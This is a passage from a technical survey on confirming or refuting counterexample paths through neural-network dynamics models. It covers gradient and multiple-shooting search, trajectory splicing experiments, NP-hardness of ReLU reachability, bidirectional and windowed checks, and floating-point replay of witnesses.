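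Suppose trajectories may start anywhere in B, there are no inputs, and the path stays in B through step 9 and enters C at step 10. Trajectories that start below 1.5 never leave B, while for those that start above it, the distance from 1.5 grows by a factor of 2.5 at each step. Only starting states between about 1.50005 and 1.50013 follow the path, and this interval is roughly 1/13,000 of the cell.

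If the search starts at x(0) = 1.8, the trajectory leaves B at once and reaches about 2,860 by step 10. The slope of the loss at this x(0) is about 65 million, so any gradient step of ordinary size overshoots, and clipping puts x(0) at 1, the lower edge of B. There the unit is off in every copy and the slope is only about 0.001. With η = 1, the search takes about 500 updates to get back to 1.5, and each update moves x(0) by more than ten times the width of the range it has to hit.

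Wu and colleagues discuss vanishing gradients for their planner TF-Plan, which searches through chained copies of a learned network. They prefer ReLU to older activation functions such as the sigmoid because an active ReLU passes the gradient on unchanged. The weights still multiply the gradient, as in the example. They also note that each step's reward enters the total directly, so its gradient does not have to come back from the end of the chain. A path loss has the same advantage, since the gradient from the cell at step 3 passes through only three copies. But a cell that the trajectory already visits contributes no gradient, and the gradient from the unsafe cell at the end has to pass through the whole chain.

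An inactive ReLU unit blocks the gradient. In the three-cell model, the term 0.5x carries the gradient past the unit. If the model were just x(t+1) = ReLU(2x(t) − 3), the slope would be zero for every starting state below 1.5, and a search that began there would never move. Residual models are less prone to this because they add the current state to the network's output. The networks that Wu and colleagues trained also have connections that skip the hidden layers.

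Even a short chain can have local minima, where every small change makes the loss worse although a distant point is better. Consider a one-step path from [0, 1] to [1, 2] in a different model:

x(1) = 0.8·ReLU(1 − 2x(0)) + 1.2·ReLU(2x(0) − 1)

The next state is 0.8 at x(0) = 0, falls to 0 at x(0) = 0.5, and rises to 1.2 at x(0) = 1. A search that starts above 0.5 finds a witness, but one that starts below 0.5 moves towards x(0) = 0 and gets stuck there, 0.2 short of the target cell. With ten uniformly random starts, the chance that all of them are below 0.5 is about one in a thousand. In a path query with dozens of unknowns, the starts that lead to a witness may make up a far smaller share of the space, in which case the same number of restarts gives much less assurance.

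### Multiple shooting

Multiple shooting breaks the chain. It treats every state x(0), …, x(T) as a separate unknown and keeps each one inside its own cell by clipping. The network's prediction from one state need not match the next state, and the loss adds up the gaps:

G = |f(x(0), u(0)) − x(1)| + … + |f(x(T−1), u(T−1)) − x(T)|

In single shooting, every candidate trajectory follows the network exactly, and the optimiser adjusts it to bring its states into the required cells. Multiple shooting instead keeps the states in their cells while the optimiser reduces the gaps between the end of each piece of the trajectory, as computed by the network, and the start of the next. When all the gaps close, the pieces form a witness. Squaring the gaps makes the loss smooth at zero, which suits most optimisers.

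Each state affects only the gaps immediately before and after it. In the three-cell model, the slope of G with respect to any one state is therefore at most 2.5 + 1 = 3.5, however long the path is. On the ten-step path through B, the search can move the late states to the values they need, such as x(9) = 1.8 and x(10) = 2.25, while earlier states settle closer to 1.5 the earlier they are in the path.

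Using one segment per step makes the problem larger, because it adds T states to choose. As a compromise, each segment can cover several steps. For example, a 100-step path can be split into 20 segments of five steps, so that the slopes multiply across only five copies of the model.

Later steps can magnify small gaps. On the ten-step path, a gap of 0.001 after the first transition would grow to about 3.8 by the end if the unit stayed on. With inputs up to 0.32, the path A, B, C is spurious, but its smallest gap is 0.002, so a tolerance of 0.01 would accept it. A joined trajectory therefore counts as a witness only after it has been replayed from x(0).

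### What a remaining gap means

Without inputs, the smallest possible gap for the path A, B, C is 0.45, because a segment that starts in A ends at 1.25 at most and a segment that reaches C must start at 1.7 or above. Since the gap cannot be zero, the path is spurious.

The same reasoning applies to any ReLU model if the cells are bounded and include their edges. The network is continuous, so some choice of states and inputs attains the smallest total gap. The path is feasible if that gap is zero and spurious otherwise. Hybrid systems lack this guarantee. *Multiple Shooting, CEGAR-based Falsification for Hybrid Systems* (Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues) gives an example in which the gaps shrink towards zero but no real trajectory exists, because the system changes mode exactly where the segments would meet.

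A local search, however, may not find the smallest gap. In the example, a search that starts with x(1) = 1.3 settles at x(1) = 1.25, where the first gap is zero and the second is 0.625. To reach the better solution at 1.7, it would have to pass through x(1) = 1.5, where the total gap is 0.75. The abstract path in this example is spurious anyway, but the model with the two ReLU terms has a feasible path on which half of all starts end with a gap of 0.2. Proving that a path is spurious would require a lower bound on the gap for every possible choice, which bound propagation and branch-and-bound provide.

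On one navigation problem in Bogomolov and colleagues' experiments, their reachability tool reported two abstract counterexamples. A basic search closed the gaps on both, but a version with additional constraints succeeded on only one. Treating that failure as proof that the other counterexample was spurious would have discarded a real counterexample.

### Experiments with trajectory splicing

*A Trajectory Splicing Approach to Concretizing Counterexamples for Hybrid Systems* (Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2013) applies multiple shooting to abstract counterexamples. The method starts from a sequence of modes and places one trajectory segment in each. A standard MATLAB optimiser then adjusts each segment's starting state and duration to minimise the gaps between segments. The corresponding path query is simpler for a dynamics model that predicts fixed time steps, because it has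 no durations to optimise.

Their first example is a bouncing ball that has to pass through a small box about 330 units away within 40 seconds. An enclosure of the reachable states showed that the ball would need exactly five bounces, if it could hit the box at all. Trajectory splicing found a hit within two seconds. Running 100,000 random simulations took about 21 minutes on four processor cores and produced three hits. S-TaLiRo, a falsification tool that searches over complete trajectories, found none in an hour. The successful throw began at a height of 3.999 and an upward speed of 4.968, and random sampling rarely picks values this close to both upper limits, which were 4 and 5.

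In the second test, a particle had to reach one of four target squares on a 25-by-25 grid where each square has its own dynamics. In 100,000 random simulations, which took 200 minutes, the particle reached the easiest target about a hundred times and the hardest once. The table gives times in seconds.

| Target | S-TaLiRo | Splicing, all segments together | Splicing, one segment at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
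| P | 482 | 0.3 | 290 |
| Q | 2,443 | 0.5 | 113 |
| R | 474 | 3 | 285 |
| S | 564 | 8 | 1,721 |

These splicing times cover only the mode sequences that led to a target. Zutshi and colleagues listed likely sequences with some guidance from the user, whereas S-TaLiRo had to search without a given sequence. The comparison is therefore unfair to S-TaLiRo as a test of finding violations from scratch, but it is more relevant to a feasibility check, where the model checker has already supplied the path. On the other sequences they tried, the final cost stayed between 0.5 and 1, and a few optimiser steps were usually enough to tell the two groups apart. The cost is therefore useful for ranking paths, although a high cost does not prove that a path is infeasible.

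The last column of the table shows a version that adjusts one segment at a time with the others fixed. The size of each subproblem does not depend on the path's length, and Zutshi and colleagues prove that the method can converge only to points that satisfy the usual conditions for a local optimum of the full problem. But it needed between 341 and 2,680 iterations on these targets and was always slower than adjusting all segments together. They suggest that it might do better on long sequences, but they did not test this. On a path query, each pass from the first state to the last would carry information about the unsafe cell back only one step, so longer paths could need more passes.

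A third set of tests looked for dangerous blood sugar levels under an artificial-pancreas controller. Using models of 18 patients, the method found dangerously high levels for five and a dangerously low level for one, taking between half a second and eight seconds for each. For some of these patients, 10,000 random simulations found no violation. In a more detailed model, splicing took 2.7 seconds, while random simulation produced about one violation every 25 minutes.

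In 2014, Zutshi and colleagues stopped using gradients, noting that their earlier method required the system's equations and could get stuck at a local optimum. Their new method samples states in a cell, simulates each for a short time, and records which cells they reach. It repeats this from the new cells to build part of the abstraction. A shortest-path algorithm then picks the paths that reach an unsafe cell with the smallest total gap, and the method searches again with smaller cells near those paths. It runs complete simulations from the initial cells to test whether any of the paths is real.

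This method found a violation in all ten runs on each of 21 problems, with an hour allowed per run. S-TaLiRo did so on 13, although it used one processor thread and the new method used four. On the four grid targets, the new method took 5 to 20 minutes on average, while gradient splicing on a known sequence took seconds, which gives a rough idea of how much time a good abstract path saves. The new method cannot prove safety because it can miss transitions. With 59 samples per cell, it has a 95% chance of finding a transition that 5% of the samples would take, but it will almost never find one that is available only from a single point of a cell.

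Bogomolov and colleagues returned to gradients but narrowed the search first. Their reachability tool computes an enclosure of the states in each mode, which supplies the abstract counterexamples and limits where each segment can start and end and how long it can last. On 19 problems, splicing found a real trajectory for all 19 with these limits but for only seven without them. On those seven, the limits shortened the total time in three cases and lengthened it in four, so they mainly helped the search succeed more often.

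A loop may also have to try many paths. In one of their navigation problems, the reachability tool reported 275 abstract counterexamples, and the method tested 231 of them before it found a real trajectory, after about ten hours.

Bound propagation can give similar limits for a path query. With inputs up to 0.35, states that enter B from A lie in [1, 1.6], and only states at 1.56 or above can reach C. Any witness for the path A, B, C therefore has x(1) between 1.56 and 1.6, and x(0) at least 0.92. A multiple-shooting search can start inside these narrow ranges.

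### Gradient search through learned models

Those experiments all used known equations. The closest evidence for learned dynamics comes from TF-Plan, which Wu and colleagues compared with HD-MILP-Plan, their integer-programming planner. TF-Plan freezes the network's weights, starts from a known state, improves a batch of random action sequences by projected gradient steps, and returns the best one. The tests used up to 1,000 updates and horizons of at most 20 steps.

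On the smaller problems, TF-Plan's plans were generally worse than HD-MILP-Plan's optimal plans but better than the plans that HD-MILP-Plan's solver had proved only to be within 20% of optimal. TF-Plan was much faster on every navigation problem, slightly slower on the reservoir problems, and about as fast on heating. Small differences in time mean little because TF-Plan ran on a GPU and HD-MILP-Plan on a laptop processor. The advantage on navigation is more meaningful because HD-MILP-Plan's integer program was hard to solve on those problems. TF-Plan also consistently beat a hand-written policy on the 20-step navigation problem, but HD-MILP-Plan produced better plans on the largest reservoir and heating problems.

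In a 10-by-10 maze, more updates produced a shorter route. After 20 updates, the route went straight through the slippery centre and needed 11 steps. After 320 updates, it went around the centre and reached the goal in 10. A path check with a fixed horizon of 10 would have missed the 10-step trajectory if it had stopped after 20 updates.

TF-Plan starts from one known state and does not enforce state limits or a goal condition. A path query is harder for this kind of search because it covers a whole initial cell and requires the state to be in a specified cell at every step. The path loss handles both requirements in principle, but the planning results do not show how well. Discrete inputs such as gear choices are also difficult, because gradient steps need continuous values and would have to search over in-between gears that don't exist. Integer programming handles discrete inputs directly.

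Most current falsification tools don't use gradients through the system. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight tools that look for violations of timed requirements, and doesn't describe any of them as differentiating through the model under test. The tools use random search, simpler surrogate models, reinforcement learning and other strategies. Each had ten attempts per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. No tool was best overall, and the report declared no winner.

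Five of the competition's models are trained on input and output data, so they are the closest to neural dynamics models. For three of them, at least one tool found a violation in all ten attempts. For a fourth, the best tool found one in three of its ten attempts, and for the fifth, no tool found any. The tools also found no violation in a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network.

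One new entrant, GLLMPro, asks the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs. In all ten attempts, its first simulation violated a requirement that a car stay below a speed of 120, while random sampling never found a violation. The prompts kept signal names such as "throttle" and "brake", so general knowledge about cars probably helped. This knowledge would help much less with a learned model whose state variables have no obvious meaning.

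The limit of 1,500 simulations suits slow, detailed engineering models. A GPU can run thousands of trajectories through a small dynamics network at once and compute a gradient for each, so a path check can use a much larger search. The competition doesn't show whether a gradient-based search would have found violations in the two trained models that proved difficult.

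## How the cost grows with the length of the path

Each extra step adds one more copy of the network to the path query, so the size of the query is proportional to the horizon T. Long paths are usually hard because the number of on/off patterns and the error in propagated bounds can both multiply with every copy, rather than because of this linear growth. Gradients can explode along the same chain in a similar way.

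Query size is easy to predict. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) needed only one on/off variable per ReLU unit in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, and they solved queries about single networks with more than 500 units. The three-reservoir plan described earlier had 16,000 on/off variables, but its solver finished in 33 seconds.

Patterns are harder to predict because only unstable units add to them. If the cells leave three units unstable at each step, a 20-step query has 60 unstable units and up to 2^60 patterns, or about a billion billion. Many of these cannot occur. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, use a geometric limit. Each unit in a first hidden layer switches on or off along a flat boundary, and N such boundaries divide a d-dimensional space into at most

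C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,d)

regions, where C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N boundaries. With 32 units and two state variables, this gives 529 regions, compared with about 4.3 billion conceivable patterns. Chaining copies can multiply the regions, however, so ten copies may have up to 529^10, which is about 10^27. The growth is still exponential in T, but it starts from a much smaller base.

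Bound error compounds because each step starts from the box that the previous step produced. If that box is too wide, the next step has to cover states that no trajectory reaches, and it adds its own error. Wider boxes also leave more units unstable, which increases the number of patterns.

### The tent map

A network with a single ReLU unit shows how differently these quantities can grow. The tent map is

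tent(x) = 2x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between 0 and 1.

When x is below 0.5, the unit is off and the map doubles x. When x is above 0.5, the unit is on and the map is 2 − 2x, which falls from 1 to 0. Applying the map twice gives a graph that rises and falls twice, with four linear pieces. Each further step doubles the number of pieces, and every on/off pattern occurs for some starting state.

| Steps | ReLU units | Linear pieces | True range | Range from interval propagation |
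|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | [0, 1] | [−2, 2] |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | [0, 1] | [−10, 4] |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | [0, 1] | [−34, 8] |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | [0, 1] | [−18,434, 1,024] |

The last column grows because interval propagation treats the two terms as independent. On the first step, 2x and 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) both lie in [0, 2], so their difference could be anywhere in [−2, 2]. On the second step, x ranges over [−2, 2], so 2x lies in [−4, 4] and the ReLU term can subtract up to 6, which gives [−10, 4].

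Better bounds stop this growth. If linear bound propagation gives the unit's lower line a slope of 0.5, the bounds on tent(x) are 0 and 1, so the box stays at [0, 1] for any number of steps. But the map still has 2^k pieces after k steps, so a question that the box cannot settle may need many case splits.

Even with plain intervals, the check also keeps error from building up over earlier steps, because it trims the box to the path's next cell before continuing. One step of interval propagation can widen a range at most sixfold here, since the term 2x contributes a factor of 2 and the ReLU term adds 4. The box is therefore never more than six cells wide before trimming, however long the path is.

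Suppose the cells are [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1]. Each cell determines whether the unit is active, so a query that fixes the cell at every step is a linear program. But a path with k transitions visits k + 1 cells, and all 2^(k+1) possible sequences are feasible. The number of paths that the model checker might report therefore grows exponentially, even though the cost of checking each one does not. An endpoint query covers all these paths at once, so its solver has to handle the activation patterns itself.

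### What NP-hardness implies

Deciding whether a ReLU network can send some point of an input region into a given output region is NP-complete, so no algorithm can answer all such queries in polynomial time unless P = NP. The problem is in NP because, given which ReLUs are on at a point that reaches the output region, a single linear program can confirm a "yes" answer.

This hardness can arise even in a one-step path query if the network is wide enough. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves it for simple specifications and networks with one layer. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves it for networks that use only ReLU activations.

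Even a narrow network can be hard to check if it has many layers. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that the problem is NP-complete for networks with one input between 0 and 1, four units per layer and a growing number of layers. With one unit per layer, the problem takes polynomial time because the network can only compute a monotonic function. The complexity for two or three units per layer is still unknown.

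Their proof stores a list of n true/false choices in the base-4 digits of the starting number, so a single number can encode any of the 2^n combinations. Later layers read one digit at a time and check whether the choices satisfy a logical formula. The layers in this construction can have different weights, whereas a path query applies the same network at every step. That restriction alone does not seem to make the problem easy. Bournez and colleagues cite an earlier construction in which a network of width three carries out one step of a Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer. Repeating that network runs the machine, but only if the starting state is an exact encoding.

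Reading the later digits means magnifying tiny differences in the starting state by an exponential factor, whereas a model of a well-damped physical system shrinks them. This suggests that long paths through stable systems are often easier to check than the worst case, but it does not prove it, because even a single step can be hard to check if the network is wide.

Hard cases also do not depend on perfectly tuned weights. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) concludes that a little randomness in the parameters does not remove them. However, this result applies to networks near deliberately difficult ones, and training on physical data may seldom produce anything similar.

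Running time also depends on the number of free variables. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that essentially no method scales better with input dimension than simple enumeration. Each step of a path adds new dimensions if the inputs are free, but if a controller chooses them, only the starting state can vary, however long the path is.

The paper suggests using networks with few linear regions, or special architectures such as networks whose output is a convex function of the input. But a guarantee about one copy of the network may not hold when copies are chained. For example, the tent map is concave, and chaining two copies of it gives a curve with two peaks, which is not concave.

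NP-hardness rules out a method that is fast on every query, but it does not predict how long a typical query about a particular path will take. The number of units that the cells leave unstable is probably a better predictor of that time than the length of the path.

### Cutting the path into windows

One way to avoid a long query is to check short stretches of the path separately. Each stretch, or window, has its own query, which includes only the cells and transitions inside it. The initial condition applies only to a window at the start of the path, and the unsafe condition only to one at the end.

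Any trajectory that follows the whole path also follows every window, so a single infeasible window proves that the path is spurious. If every window is feasible, the path may still be spurious, because the witnesses for two windows may pass through the same cell at different states and so not join into one trajectory.

In the three-cell model without inputs, the path A, B, B, C is spurious because trajectories from A never rise above 1.5 and so never reach C. The windows A, B, B and B, B, C are both feasible, however, since 0.8 moves to 1.15 and then to 1.325, and 1.6 moves to 1.75 and then to 2.125. If the path has more visits to B, it is still spurious and every shorter window is still feasible. This is because a trajectory from A can stay in B indefinitely, and one that starts just above 1.5 can stay in B for as long as the window requires before entering C.

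Checking short windows of the path works well when a few consecutive steps are enough to make it infeasible. With three unstable units per step, a 40-step query can have up to 2^120 activation patterns. A window of five transitions has at most 2^15, so all 36 such windows together have at most about 1.2 million. An infeasible window is also more useful than an infeasible prefix. Every step uses the same network, so the window rules out every path that contains the same sequence of cells at any position.

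The windows have to overlap. Cutting the path A, B, C at B gives two feasible one-step windows and misses the break between them. Windows of five transitions that start every two steps include every run of four transitions. If a shorter remainder is left at the end of the path, it needs its own window. More overlap catches more breaks but requires more queries.

### Unrolling a few steps at a time

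Restarts keep some of the information that separate windows discard. The check unrolls m steps, encloses the reachable states in a box, trims the box to the current cell, and starts the next block from the trimmed box. In the three-cell model, even m = 1 is enough to refute the path A, B, B, C, because the box entering B is only [1, 1.25] and the next one is [1.25, 1.375].

Each restart discards the dependencies between the state variables. A larger m preserves them for longer but makes each block harder to solve. A witness within one block also doesn't prove that the full trace is feasible, because it may start from a state in the box that no trajectory from the initial cell reaches.

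Chang and colleagues compared full unrolling with restarts on two standard control problems with known dynamics. In the first, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Its starting positions covered an interval only 0.01 wide, and its controller had one hidden ReLU unit and three possible actions. The solver, which combined Z3 with Gurobi, still needed more than 60,000 seconds once the horizon exceeded 38 steps. In the second problem, balancing a pole on a cart, the solver exceeded that time for every controller beyond 10 steps.

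Each copy of the network had only one hidden unit, so the ReLUs were only part of the difficulty. The solver also had to choose among the actions at each step and handle the approximated equations of motion. A neural dynamics model would have no such equations, but it would probably have many more units.

With restarts after every one or two steps, the analysis ran to 200 steps on the car and 25 on the pole. The car controllers included one with two hidden layers of 32 units, and the pole controllers had one or two layers of eight units. The resulting sets can be too large because each restart encloses the reachable states in a rectangle, and the errors from doing so accumulate.

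The study mainly aimed to simplify each copy before unrolling. Chang and colleagues converted each controller into an equivalent decision tree, which took less than a minute. For the one-unit controller, the tree had three leaves and raised the limit on full unrolling from 38 steps to 64. With restarts, trees made verification up to 21 times faster on the car and twice as fast on the pole. A similar tree for a dynamics model would need a linear formula at each leaf instead of an action, and could become very large when the state has many dimensions.

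In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) measured the effect of increasing m. They tested the emergency braking system described earlier and an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. In both, each step of the unrolled loop contains an image generator, a controller and the equations of motion. After each block, the method rounds the reachable set out to whole grid cells and starts the next block from those cells.

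The table covers the braking system, whose controller acts ten times a second and has to stop a car before it hits an obstacle. Simulations found collisions starting from about 3,500 of the 10,000 cells. The times are totals, converted to what a single machine would take.

| Steps per block | Convolutional networks: cells proven safe | Hours | Transformer networks: cells proven safe | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
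| 1 | 390 | 125 | 390 | 2,631 |
| 2 | 2,892 | 169 | 2,890 | 3,113 |
| 3 | 5,739 | 374 | 5,707 | 3,609 |

The convolutional version has eight convolutional layers, and the transformer version has 22 convolutional layers and two self-attention layers. When the block length was tripled, the convolutional version took three times as long, but almost 15 times as many cells were proved safe. The same change added only 37% to the transformer version's time.

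The trade-off was much worse for the taxiing problem. Its network has eight fully connected layers, and Cai and colleagues computed its outputs exactly instead of bounding them. Using two steps per block instead of one reduced the final reachable set from 383 cells to 240, but increased the time from 51 hours to 3,955. Exact methods may gain less from longer blocks because they have to track many more pieces as the unrolled network grows, though the two problems also differ in other ways.

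Rounding to whole cells is especially harmful when the state moves slowly. With a braking controller that acted 20 times a second, the one-step method could not prove any cell safe. Even for a nearly stationary car far from the obstacle, rounding moved the reachable set one cell closer at every step until it reached the obstacle. A path check can avoid this by starting each block from the trimmed box instead of the whole cell.

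Longer time steps also help. With three-step blocks, the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% at 20 control steps a second to 7.4% at ten and 3.5% at five. Simulations found only 4.4% more unsafe cells at the lowest rate than at the highest. Similarly, a dynamics model trained to predict 0.2 seconds ahead needs a quarter as many copies as one that predicts 0.05 seconds ahead. But it could miss an unsafe state that occurs briefly between two predictions, and each copy might need to be a larger network.

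### Working from both ends

Working from both ends of the path also shortens the unrolled network. The check computes one set of states forward from the initial cell and another backward from the unsafe region. If the two sets do not overlap at the step where the computations meet, the path is spurious. If the sets are only enclosures of the exact sets, an overlap does not show whether the path is feasible.

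In the three-cell model, one six-step path starts in A, stays in B for five states and ends in C. After three steps forward from A, the state is at most 1.4375. Calculating three steps back from C shows that the state at the same point must be at least 1.532. The two ranges do not overlap, so the path is spurious, and neither calculation had to cover more than three steps.

Working from both ends of the path can save less computation than the number of pieces suggests. If the number of pieces doubles at every step, 20 steps forward produce about a million pieces, while ten steps from each end produce 1,024 on each side. However, an exact comparison may still have to test every forward piece against every backward piece, which is about a million tests. Enclosing each side in a box avoids these tests but loses precision.

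Working backward is also harder than working forward. In the tent map, every state below 1 has two predecessors. The states that reach [0.9, 1] in one step form the interval [0.45, 0.55], but those that reach it in two steps form two intervals, [0.225, 0.275] and [0.725, 0.775]. The number of intervals doubles with every further step, and a single box around them all would include the large gaps between them. Here too, the path's cells can rule out some of the intervals. If the path's cell two steps back is [0.5, 1], only [0.725, 0.775] remains.

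*Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) uses forward bounds to enclose the controller's output between linear functions, then solves linear programs to find which states could reach the target. This avoids running the network in reverse. The method certified a simplified ground robot in a collision-avoidance problem where forward analysis failed. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) extended it to nonlinear dynamics and certified a system with six state variables. The same approach suits a dynamics model, because once linear functions enclose f over a cell, a linear program can bound the states in that cell that could move to the next one.

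Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) give the clearest timings in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. They compared FABRIC, which works from both ends, with the forward method of OvertPoly, the integer-programming tool described earlier. For each of three systems with known dynamics, they trained controllers with 0.5, 1 and 2 times as many neurons as the ARCH competition's controller. The competition's unicycle controller has 500 ReLU units, so the largest unicycle controller they trained should have about 1,000. The table gives the range of times, across the three sizes, for proving that each system avoids unsafe states.

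| Problem | State variables | Forward steps | Backward steps | Forward only | FABRIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 15 | 5 | 2–3 s | 6–9 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 47 | 3 | 1,158–2,928 s | 260–409 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 8 | 2 | 5,823–7,223 s | 3,459–4,182 s |

FABRIC was about three times slower on the easy cart problem, about 1.7 times faster on attitude control, and four to seven times faster on the unicycle, where it replaced only the last three forward steps. The comparison also covered reaching a goal, for which FABRIC was slower on attitude control, but a path check needs only the part about unsafe states.

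The forward side gets most of the steps because backward steps take more work. A backward step must consider every state in the system's operating region that might lead to the target. FABRIC computes a box around these states, uses it as a smaller operating region, and repeats the calculation. In a separate attitude-control test with five backward steps, repeating the calculation made the final box about 200 times smaller in volume, or about 2.4 times narrower in each of the six coordinates. For the smallest controller, it also increased the time from 78 seconds to 1,166 seconds. A path check could need fewer repetitions because the cells already restrict the state at every step.

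### Reusing work between checks

Checking a path's prefixes separately repeats much of the work. The queries for all prefixes of a 50-step path contain 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 copies of the network in total. An incremental solver keeps one query and adds one copy of the network for each step. Bounds and learned conflicts from a shorter prefix remain valid because the longer query only adds constraints. But if the solver applied the unsafe condition to the end of a shorter query, it must remove that condition and any conclusions that depended on it before continuing.

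Witnesses can also reduce the number of solver calls. If a witness for the first ten steps enters the next cell when the network runs for one more step, it is also a witness for the first eleven. Otherwise, the solver still has to look for another. Incremental solving doesn't reduce the number of patterns in the longest query, and it uses memory to store earlier results.

Work done on one path can also be reused on others that begin with the same cells. Kundu, Sarkar and Ray (2025), in *A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems*, store the reachable sets from each path check and reuse them on later paths. Their systems consist of several objects that follow linear equations and switch between modes, with no neural networks. Each step of a path is one switch, not a fixed interval of time. They use a solver to propose a path to the unsafe mode, then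 try to refute it with a reachability calculation.

The table compares the method with and without its optimisations for reusing results. In all four examples, vehicles move on a grid, and the equations of motion can change from square to square.

| Problem | Modes | State variables | Maximum path length | Set computations, without → with reuse | Time, without → with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
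| Two vehicles, 3-by-3 grid, unsafe | 81 | 8 | 6 | 7 → 7 | 0.44 → 0.50 s |
| Five vehicles, 3-by-3 grid, safe | 59,049 | 20 | 10 | 326 → 102 | 67 → 61 s |
| Two vehicles, 25-by-25 grid, safe | 390,625 | 8 | 8 | 738 → 219 | 416 → 299 s |
| Two vehicles, 25-by-25 grid, unsafe | 390,625 | 8 | 25 | 10,528 → 1,532 | 3,054 → 662 s |

Reuse helped most when the loop had to check many paths, and it did not help on the smallest problem. At most, it reduced the time by a factor of 4.6. "Unsafe" here means that an enclosure overlapped the unsafe region, so these runs did not have to produce a witness. The times therefore measure how quickly the method reaches an undecided path and do not include the time needed to confirm it.

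Their cache reuses a result only when both the mode and the set of entering states match an earlier case. A path check could also reuse a result when the mode matches and the new set lies inside an old one, because the old enclosure is still valid, though it may be looser than necessary.

When results are cached for whole cells, a longer horizon adds little computation. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) applies this approach to a version of the hill-climbing car, using a controller with five hidden layers of 30 units and a state space divided into 341,523 cells. The verifier ReluVal took 73 seconds to find every action the controller could take in each cell, while Reluplex took 57,360 seconds. Computing the reachable cells over time then took a few seconds and proved that the car reaches the goal from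 every starting state.

This method can handle paths well beyond the 38-step limit on full unrolling, but it cannot replace a path check because it treats every state in a reached cell as possible at the next step. The abstraction produced the spurious path by making the same assumption. The cache can refute such a path only if it stores results for the states that actually enter a cell, and those states can differ from one path to the next.

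## Confirming that an answer is correct

A solver's answer to a path query can be correct for the query but wrong for the network that an engineer runs. The query treats every weight and state as an exact real number. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits in the common 32-bit format and sixteen in the 64-bit one, and it rounds the result of almost every operation. Many solvers also compute in floating point and accept solutions that violate a constraint within a small tolerance, often 0.000001.

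The tent map shows how much the two versions can differ. Over the real numbers, a trajectory that starts at exactly 2/3 stays there forever, so a path that repeats the cell [0.5, 1] any number of times is feasible. But a computer cannot store 2/3 exactly. The nearest 32-bit number is too large by about 0.00000002, and the map doubles that error at every step. The state is exactly 1 at step 24 and 0 from step 25 onwards. No other starting state in the cell lasts longer, because all of them are multiples of 2^−24 and each step removes one binary digit. If a solver reports that a 30-step path through this cell is feasible, its answer is correct only for the mathematical network, because the deployed network cannot follow that path.

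### Replaying a witness

A "feasible" verdict is easy to test. The loop takes the starting state and inputs from the solver, rounds them to numbers the network can accept, and ignores the later states that the solver computed. It then runs the deployed network and checks that

- x(0) is an initial state and every input is allowed, with no tolerance,
- every computed state lies in its cell, and
- the last state is unsafe.

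The replay should use the same hardware, number format and software as the real application, because floating-point sums depend on the order of the terms. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built a network whose behaviour depended on this order. On one GPU setup, its behaviour changed when they processed ten inputs at a time instead of one. If the application handles one state at a time, a check that replays thousands of trajectories in one batch should therefore rerun the final witness on its own.

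The abstraction's own membership rule determines which cell contains a state on a boundary. In the three-cell model with inputs up to 0.35, branch-and-bound found a witness for the path A, B, C that starts at x(0) = 1. If cells exclude their upper edges, 1 belongs to B, so the trajectory follows B, B, C and is a violation only if 1 is an initial state. A later state may also fall just across an edge, outside the cell given by the path, but the trajectory is still a violation if it runs from the initial region to the unsafe one.

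### How small errors grow

Suppose a solver lets each equation x(t+1) = f(x(t)) fail by 0.000001, and the map stretches distances by 2.5 per step, as the three-cell model does above 1.5. Ten steps after the first error, that error alone has grown to

0.000001 × 2.5^10 ≈ 0.0095.

The later errors add to it, and if they all point the same way, the total is about 0.016. In general, with an error of at most e per step and a stretch factor of L, the replayed state after T steps can differ from the solver's by up to

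e(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

This limit is about 61 for L = 2.5 and 20 steps, which is much wider than any cell in the example, but for L = 0.5 it never exceeds 0.000002 for any number of steps. Zutshi and colleagues accepted gaps of about 0.000001 between trajectory segments and found that simulation almost always confirmed the violation. However, their bouncing-ball path had only five segments.

A witness that stays well inside its cells avoids the problem. The engineer can add an unknown m to the query, require every state to lie at least m from each edge of its cell, and have the solver maximize m. For the path A, B, C with inputs up to 0.35, the largest m is about 0.044, with states of 0.956, 1.578 and 2.044. The accumulated error over two steps is at most 0.0000035, so the replay cannot leave the path. On longer paths, later cells need a larger margin than earlier ones.

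If the best margin is smaller than the possible error, whether the replay succeeds depends on how the network rounds. If it fails, gradient search on the deployed network, starting from the solver's solution, may find one that succeeds.

### How VNN-COMP judges counterexamples

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the competition judges thousands of such answers. The organisers run each counterexample's input through ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and ignore any output that the tool reported. If two tools disagree, the one that reported a violation has to supply a counterexample that works. A correct answer earns 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

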